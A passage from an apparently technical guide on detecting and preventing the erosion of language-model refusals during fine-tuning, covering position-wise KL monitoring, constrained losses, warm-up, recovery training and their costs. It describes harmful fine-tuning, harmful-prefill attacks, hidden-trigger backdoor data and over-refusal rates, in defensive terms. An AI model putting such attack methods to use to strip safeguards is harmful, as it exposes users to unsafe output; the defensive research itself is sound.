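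A diffusion model's final text may not show how close the model came to refusing. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe responses, a refusal word was at some point the top prediction for one of the first 16 positions, but the model committed to one in only 4.1%. The refusal signal lasted about 7 steps on average in unsafe responses and 21 in safe ones.

To monitor such a model, a team would give it and the reference model the same partly filled response and record the KL between their predictions by step as well as by position. Wang and colleagues did not study fine-tuning, so no one has yet measured how these predictions change as a diffusion model loses its refusals.

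### Choosing where to count from

The practical rule is to locate the decision separately for each model and response format, then count positions from there. In a chat model without a reasoning trace, the decision usually comes at the start of the response. In other models, it may come at the end of the trace, on a decision line, at the end of the first sentence or in an early denoising step.

The shape of the curve depends heavily on where counting starts. Suppose a model's traces are spread evenly between 200 and 2,000 tokens, and training changes only the first token of the final answer, by 4.1 nats. Counting from the start of the response spreads that change over 1,800 positions, with an average of about 0.002 nats at each, while counting from the end of the trace puts all 4.1 nats at position one.

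The landmark has to be recognisable from the text written so far, like the marker that closes a trace. The KL after the landmark is then a valid part of the sequence KL, provided that the text comes from the first-named model and that responses which never reach the landmark count as zero. The chain rule no longer applies if the landmark can be placed only in hindsight, because such a landmark selects responses by their outcome. An example is the first harmful sentence in each response that a judge marked unsafe.

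To test a candidate, a team can again cut sampled responses to borderline requests and generate new continuations from each cut, this time cutting throughout the trace and into the answer. Suppose a reasoning model refuses a request half the time, and the continuations are as follows.

| Where the response is cut | Refusing share of continuations | Variance in refusals explained by the text so far |
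|---|---|---|
| After 5 tokens of the trace | 45% or 55% | 1% |
| Halfway through the trace | 30% or 70% | 16% |
| At the end of the trace | 5% or 95% | 81% |
| After 5 tokens of the answer | 1% or 99% | 96% |

Most of the decision falls in the second half of the trace, and some of it in the first words of the answer, so a monitor at the start of the response would miss nearly all of it. The team should add cuts in the second half of the trace and track KL both there and at the start of the answer. With 20 continuations from each cut, chance alone makes the text appear to explain about 5% of the variance when the true refusal rate is 50% at every cut, so measuring the 1% in the top row would take far more continuations.

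The cuts show which stretch of text matters, but not which token. To find the token, the team can take a refusing and a complying response to the same request, swap the text at the suspected decision point and check whether the outcomes swap too. The swapped text should be text the model writes by itself. Otherwise the test can repeat the ambiguity in Yang and colleagues' experiment, where an unusual first token changed the outcome although the usual first tokens barely predict it.

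Finally, the team should test the monitor itself on one checkpoint known to have lost refusals and several known to have kept them. If the KL counted from the chosen point doesn't separate them, the team has picked the wrong point or there is more than one. The team should also repeat the cuts on the current model during training, because training can move the decision, as it did in *ShallowDefend*. If a chat model learns to reason before it answers, the decision might move past the first five tokens, but a monitor set up for the reference model would still measure KL there.

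## Protecting refusals during further training

If a team's probe set shows that refusals are eroding, the team can change further training to keep the model's probabilities for the opening tokens close to the reference model's, so that fewer responses start to comply. It can also train the model to return to refusing after it has started to comply.

In the earlier formula for harmful responses, the first option holds down *q*, the probability of a complying opening, and the second raises *s*, the probability of backing out of one. Neither targets *u*, the probability that a refusing opening turns into compliance, but some 2026 results suggest that *u* needs its own protection. The constraints below were all tested from the start of fine-tuning, so a team whose model has already lost refusals would do best to go back to the reference model or a checkpoint that passed its tests.

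### A separate constraint for each position

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning minimises $-\ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for every token of the training answers. Qi and colleagues replace that loss with one that also refers to the reference model:

$$\ell_t = -\frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \ln \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

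The constant $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint at position *t*. When it is close to zero, the loss is the ordinary one plus a constant. When it is very large, the loss is zero as long as the model gives the training token at least the probability the reference model gave it, so raising the probability further doesn't reduce the loss.

In between, the gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a weight. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was under the reference model:

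| Rise in the training token's probability | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 | Weight at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 10 times | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 100 times | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |

Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 at the first token, 2 at the second to fifth, and 0.1 after that. Tokens after the fifth therefore train almost normally, while the second to fifth receive almost no gradient once their probability has risen tenfold. The first token is less constrained than the next four. A complying first token with a probability of 0.001 under the reference model could reach 0.1 and still receive 18% of the usual gradient. The gradient weight never reaches zero, so the constraint slows the change but can't rule it out.

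Qi and colleagues also derive this loss from a reinforcement learning objective in which the KL penalty has a separate weight at each position. A standard KL penalty uses the same weight at every position, so a team that strengthens it to protect the first five tokens also restrains the hundreds that follow.

### Which positions need the constraint

The hardest test fine-tuned models on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers for 25 epochs (passes through the data). Ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's unsafe rate from 1.5% to 88.9%, while fine-tuning with the position-weighted constraint raised it to 4.6%. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT's final rate was 81.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.9% with the constraint.

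These results don't yet show that position matters, because a constraint on every token might work equally well. Qi and colleagues tested this on Llama-2 by giving all positions the same $\beta$. The table includes a second harmful dataset, which trains the model to present itself as completely obedient. It also includes accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after fine-tuning on those problems.

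| Constraint | Unsafe rate, harmful answers | Unsafe rate, obedient persona | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 79.5% | 41.7% |
| β = 0.1 at every position | 86.2% | 41.6% | 39.4% |
| β = 0.5 at every position | 7.2% | 17.1% | 34.8% |
| β = 2 at every position | 0.5% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Position-weighted | 4.6% | 8.1% | 37.4% |

The second and last rows differ only in the constraint on the first five positions. Tightening it lowers the unsafe rate from 86.2% to 4.6% and GSM8K accuracy by 2 points. This is strong evidence that harmful fine-tuning removes this model's refusals mainly by changing the opening tokens.

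A strong constraint at every position is even safer, but it reduces accuracy on the math problems to 2.1%. The model solved 25.5% of them before the further training, so the constraint did more than keep it from improving. One possible reason is that the loss constrains only the probabilities of the training tokens and doesn't directly limit how probability moves among the others. The losses were much smaller on two other tasks. Compared with position weighting, the score fell from 50.1% to 42.5% on Samsum, the set of dialogue summaries, and from 98.5% to 92.6% on a task of writing database queries.

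A moderate uniform constraint comes closer to matching position weighting. With $\beta = 0.5$ at every position, the unsafe rate after training on harmful answers is 7.2% and GSM8K accuracy is 34.8%, each less than 3 points worse than with position weighting. The gap is wider for the obedient persona, where the unsafe rate is 17.1% with the uniform constraint and 8.1% with position weighting. A team that can't easily change its loss by position could therefore get much of the protection from a well-chosen uniform constraint, with some loss of task accuracy.

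### Warm-up and harmless data

Most teams don't train on harmful answers, and for them the ablation says less. On Samsum, ordinary fine-tuning raised the unsafe rate to 23.4%, but even the weak uniform constraint kept it to 3.9%. Most of that protection came from another part of the recipe. In the constrained runs, Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates, a practice called warm-up. They then tested the two measures separately:

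| Training on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Unsafe rate, harmful answers | Unsafe rate, Samsum |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 23.4% |
| Ordinary with warm-up | 89.4% | 3.8% |
| Constrained without warm-up | 29.1% | 23.1% |
| Constrained with warm-up | 4.6% | 3.2% |

Warm-up alone has no effect against harmful answers but gives nearly all the benefit on Samsum, where it did not reduce task performance (51.9% against 51.7%).

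Chat models usually open answers with stock phrases, but the Samsum answers begin directly, so the gradients on the first few tokens are very large at the start of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues suggest that these large updates also disturb refusals, which begin at the same positions. The early rise in the unsafe rate is consistent with this, since it reached 22.1% after ten updates and about 25% after more than 600. The constraint alone can't help at that stage because its weight is 1 until the model has changed.

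On the database task, by contrast, the constraint alone kept the unsafe rate to 2.0% and warm-up alone kept it to 3.3%, compared with 15.4% for ordinary training. Warm-up is still worth trying first for a team with harmless data, because it requires no reference model or new loss.

### Protecting refusal words at every position

Position weighting relies on knowing which token positions determine whether the model refuses. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* instead constrains its short list of refusal-related tokens wherever they could occur. During fine-tuning, a forward KL penalty compares the reference and current models' probabilities for only those tokens, with more weight on the tokens whose probabilities safety training raised most.

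The paper does not apply the KL penalty to the whole vocabulary because a weak penalty let the refusal tokens lose probability, while a strong one kept the model from learning the task. Uniform constraints had the same problem in Qi and colleagues' ablation. The paper avoids it by choosing which tokens to constrain instead of which positions.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the top ten entries on the list include "cannot", but also "I", "can", "or", "but" and the comma. The penalty therefore applies to much ordinary text, though it doesn't affect most technical vocabulary.

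To limit how much harmful training answers affect the reference model's predictions, the method runs that model twice at each position, once with the full context and once with only the response so far, and mixes the two predictions. Without the prompt, the reference model evaluates the response as text, much as it does when a new assistant header interrupts a harmful answer.

In tests on four model families and three tasks, with harmful examples making up 0 to 10% of the data, unsafe rates ranged from 5.75% to 9.27% on StrongREJECT and from 13.5% to 29.5% on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. Task accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

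A team that implements this penalty should check how the code scales the current model's probabilities. If it rescales them to sum to one over the list, the penalty measures only their relative proportions. The total probability of all the listed tokens could then fall from 90% to 9% without increasing the penalty.

### Anchoring the first token on a few prompts

Both methods described so far apply the constraint to the user's training examples. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to eight fixed harmful requests that the developer chooses in advance. At every update, one penalty measures KL(current model ‖ original model) at the first response position on those requests. A second term trains the model to write a complete standard refusal to each.

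They fine-tuned five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples for 600 updates, then tested them on three sets of requests for malicious code. The table gives the average rates of unsafe responses.

| Safety terms in the loss | Average unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| None | 95.1% |
| First-position KL | 71.9% |
| First-position KL and the refusal's first token | 61.7% |
| Complete refusal | 43.3% |
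| First-position KL and complete refusal | 23.1% |

Anchoring the first position protects refusals far less here than Qi and colleagues' constraint did on Llama-2. The anchor covers one position instead of five, and it acts on eight prompts instead of every training answer, so the weak result isn't evidence against position weighting.

A stronger anchor did not reliably lower the unsafe rate. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average unsafe rate was 76.7% at a penalty weight of 0.6, 47.2% at 1.5 and 92.4% at 3.0. Each setting had one training seed, so some of this variation may be chance.

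The gain from training on the complete refusal suggests that some models stop refusing after the opening. Tian and colleagues observed this directly in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B after fine-tuning it on harmful cybersecurity examples. The model still gave refusing openings a probability of at least 0.9 for 32 of 110 harmful requests, but in 22 of those 32 cases it began to refuse and then produced harmful content. In the formula, *u* was about 0.7 on requests where *q* was at most 0.1. A monitor that measured only the probability of refusing openings would have rated these requests among the safest.

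Across these code benchmarks, the original models had an average unsafe rate of 52.0%. The combined method left them safer than they began, so it added new safety training as well as preserving the old. It did this with only eight requests, repeated 600 times.

### Penalties that depend on the example

A developer who accepts other people's data may prefer a penalty that tightens only when the data look dangerous. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, give each batch a risk score *s* between 0 and 1 and minimise

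$$(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \beta = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s$$

The risk score *s* comes either from a linear probe on the reference model's activations at the end of the prompt or from a separate model that judges the generated responses. As the score rises, the model learns less from the answer and the KL penalty holds it closer to the reference model. This *s* is unrelated to the probability of backing out.

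Goel and colleagues compared their method with Qi and colleagues' objective on five newer models. The first pair of result columns shows unsafe rates after training on 300 harmful examples. The second pair shows unsafe rates on requests that contain a hidden trigger, after training on data that teach the model to comply when the trigger is present and refuse normally otherwise.

| Model | Position-weighted, harmful data | Risk-weighted, harmful data | Position-weighted, trigger | Risk-weighted, trigger |
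|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 5.3% | 1.7% | 9.3% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3% | 3.7% | 21.0% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.7% | 6.7% | 42.3% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.7% | 5.7% | 46.0% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.0% | 9.1% | 44.3% | 18.0% |

Position weighting still works well against plain harmful data, where ordinary fine-tuning reached about 97% on every model. This extends the Llama-2 and Gemma results to later models. Position weighting is much weaker against the hidden trigger on four of the five models, and a probe set without the trigger wouldn't reveal this weakness. For example, Llama-3.2-3B gave unsafe responses to only 8% of requests without the trigger.

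The training examples and these test requests both come from HEx-PHI, so the first comparison may partly measure resistance to memorising particular answers. But the advantage also holds on other tests. Averaged over the five models and five safety benchmarks, 6.5% of responses were harmful with risk weighting, 8.9% with position weighting and 62.9% with ordinary fine-tuning.

A dataset of only harmful examples is also the easiest case for a risk score, because the model should learn almost nothing from it. Harmless data that weaken refusals are a harder case. *SafeCOMM* found that training on questions about telecommunications standards raised unsafe rates. These questions contain no harmful intent, so a probe for harmful intent should score them low and leave the penalty near its minimum. The judge is more likely to catch this, but only if it evaluates the model's responses to harmful requests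 as well as to the training prompts.

### Training the model to recover

The second option accepts that some responses will start badly. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each with a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer and then a refusal. The model learns to produce the refusal given everything before it:

$$0.2 \times \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln \pi(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + 0.8 \times \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln \pi(y' \mid x')\big]$$

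Here *h* is the harmful answer, *k* is the number of tokens from *h* given to the model, and *r* is the refusal. Half the time *k* is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term uses harmless instructions with Llama-2-7B-Chat's own earlier answers to preserve its normal behaviour.

Ordinary safety training includes almost no examples of this kind. After the additional training, prefilling 5, 10, 20 and 40 tokens of a harmful answer gave unsafe rates of 2.8%, 2.9%, 3.4% and 4.5%, compared with 42% to 57% for the original model. The KL from the base model on harmful answers also rose at later positions, as expected from deeper safety training. The training also helped when no answer was prefilled. Under varied decoding settings, the unsafe rate on HEx-PHI fell from 54.9% to 11.3%, and the success rate of an automated jailbreak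 fell from 36.5% to 18.4%.

All four prefill lengths fall within the 100 tokens used in training, so they don't show how the model responds to longer harmful prefills. Research presented at ICML 2026 found that matching only probabilities can overstate how far into a response refusals hold. A team should therefore generate full continuations, including some from longer prefills and from a different source of text.

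Recovery training also made ordinary refusals more durable. After fine-tuning on Samsum, the recovery-trained model had an unsafe rate of 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original. Half the safety examples were plain refusals, so extra standard safety training may explain part of this difference. Fine-tuning on harmful data still raised the recovery-trained model's unsafe rate to 55.2%.

The recovery skill may not last as long as the refusals. Within 50 updates on harmless instructions, the Gemma model in *Any-Depth Alignment* lost most of its ability to recover. A team that relies on recovery training would need to include some recovery examples in every later run, or at least repeat the prefill test after each run.

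Qi and colleagues combined the two options by fine-tuning the recovery-trained model with the position-weighted constraint and warm-up. The unsafe rate after harmful data was 5.2%, no better than the 4.6% from the constraint alone. For the obedient persona, the rate fell from 8.1% to 3.0%. They found no consistent gain across the attacks, but the combination also covers responses that have already started to comply, where a constraint on five tokens does nothing.

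### Allowing more KL during safety training

The developer of the reference model can also prepare it for fine-tuning that it won't control. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, train for the worst safety reward that any model within a given KL distance would get. They show that this amounts to maximising

$$-\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

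averaged over prompts, minus the usual KL penalty towards the model from before safety training. A small $\lambda$ makes rare bad responses count heavily, while a very large one gives back the average reward that GRPO maximises.

Suppose refusing earns a reward of 1 and complying earns 0, with $\lambda = 0.2$, the value chosen for safety. Under the new objective, a model that refuses 99% of the time scores 0.82, and one that refuses 99.9% of the time scores 0.97. Their average rewards barely differ, at 0.99 and 0.999. The new objective therefore continues to strengthen refusals after ordinary training has almost nothing left to gain, and a more confident refusal takes more KL to overturn.

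Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B models in this way, then fine-tuned them on general instructions and on GSM8K. Both kept more of their safety than versions trained with GRPO. Mistral's advantage was not a result of learning less from fine-tuning, since it scored 56.2% on GSM8K afterward, compared with 55.5% for the GRPO version.

They also report that safety survived later fine-tuning better when safety training used a weaker KL penalty, which let the model move further from its starting point. During safety training, KL measures how far the model has moved from its less safe predecessor, so a tight limit may leave the new behaviour shallow. Keeping KL low in later training is consistent with this result, because KL is then measured from the safety-trained model.

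Young's analysis suggests one way this could happen. In the earlier example, where the base model stayed harmful after 90% of complying openings, the best policy at $\lambda = 5$ stayed harmful after 5.7% of them. Halving the relative weight of the KL penalty doubles $\lambda$ to 10 and lowers that share to about 0.04%. A weaker KL penalty therefore favors deeper safety, although training still has to sample enough complying openings to learn it.

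The same experiments suggest that a fixed limit on averaged KL that protects one reference model could be too loose for another. Across 48 fine-tuning settings, Mistral's safety reward fell as per-token KL grew, so the average was somewhat informative about safety. But at similar KL, the models trained with the new objective generally kept a higher safety reward than the GRPO models.

### What protection costs

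The most visible drawback of protecting refusals is lost task accuracy. With position weighting, Llama-2's GSM8K accuracy was 4.3 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, while Gemma's was no lower. On Samsum and the database task, neither model lost more than 2 points. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with an older model's, recovery training lowered Llama-2's win rate from 51.8% to 49.5%.

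Tian and colleagues report that their trained models scored 48.4% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 42.0% for the original models. These runs trained only on harmful examples, so the result shows that the models kept their programming ability, but not that they could learn a new skill while the safety terms were active.

Over-refusal depends heavily on the settings. With the chosen weights, Tian and colleagues' models refused 2.7% of XSTest's safe questions, slightly fewer than the original models' 4.3%. For Llama-3.2-3B, over-refusal rose from 2.4% to 16.1% when the weight on the refusal term was halved, and to 14.9% when it was doubled. Their undefended models refused 59% of the safe questions, a strange result for models trained to comply, so the original models are the better comparison. A team should test its model on its own set of harmless but alarming-looking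 requests every time it changes a penalty.

The third drawback is that the monitor becomes less informative. Once training penalises KL over the opening tokens, a low reading there may show only that the penalty is working. First-position anchoring gives reason for caution, because it targeted this KL directly and still left most responses to the test requests unsafe. The penalty might also shift the model's changes to later positions, which the monitor doesn't cover.

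The probe set should therefore exclude the prompts used in the penalty, and the team should choose penalty weights on a third set so that it doesn't tune on the final test. The KL curve should extend past the last constrained position. For recovery training, prefill tests should use harmful openings unlike those in the training examples. Most importantly, the release decision needs a measurement that the loss doesn't use, such as judged samples of complete responses generated under the settings users will get.
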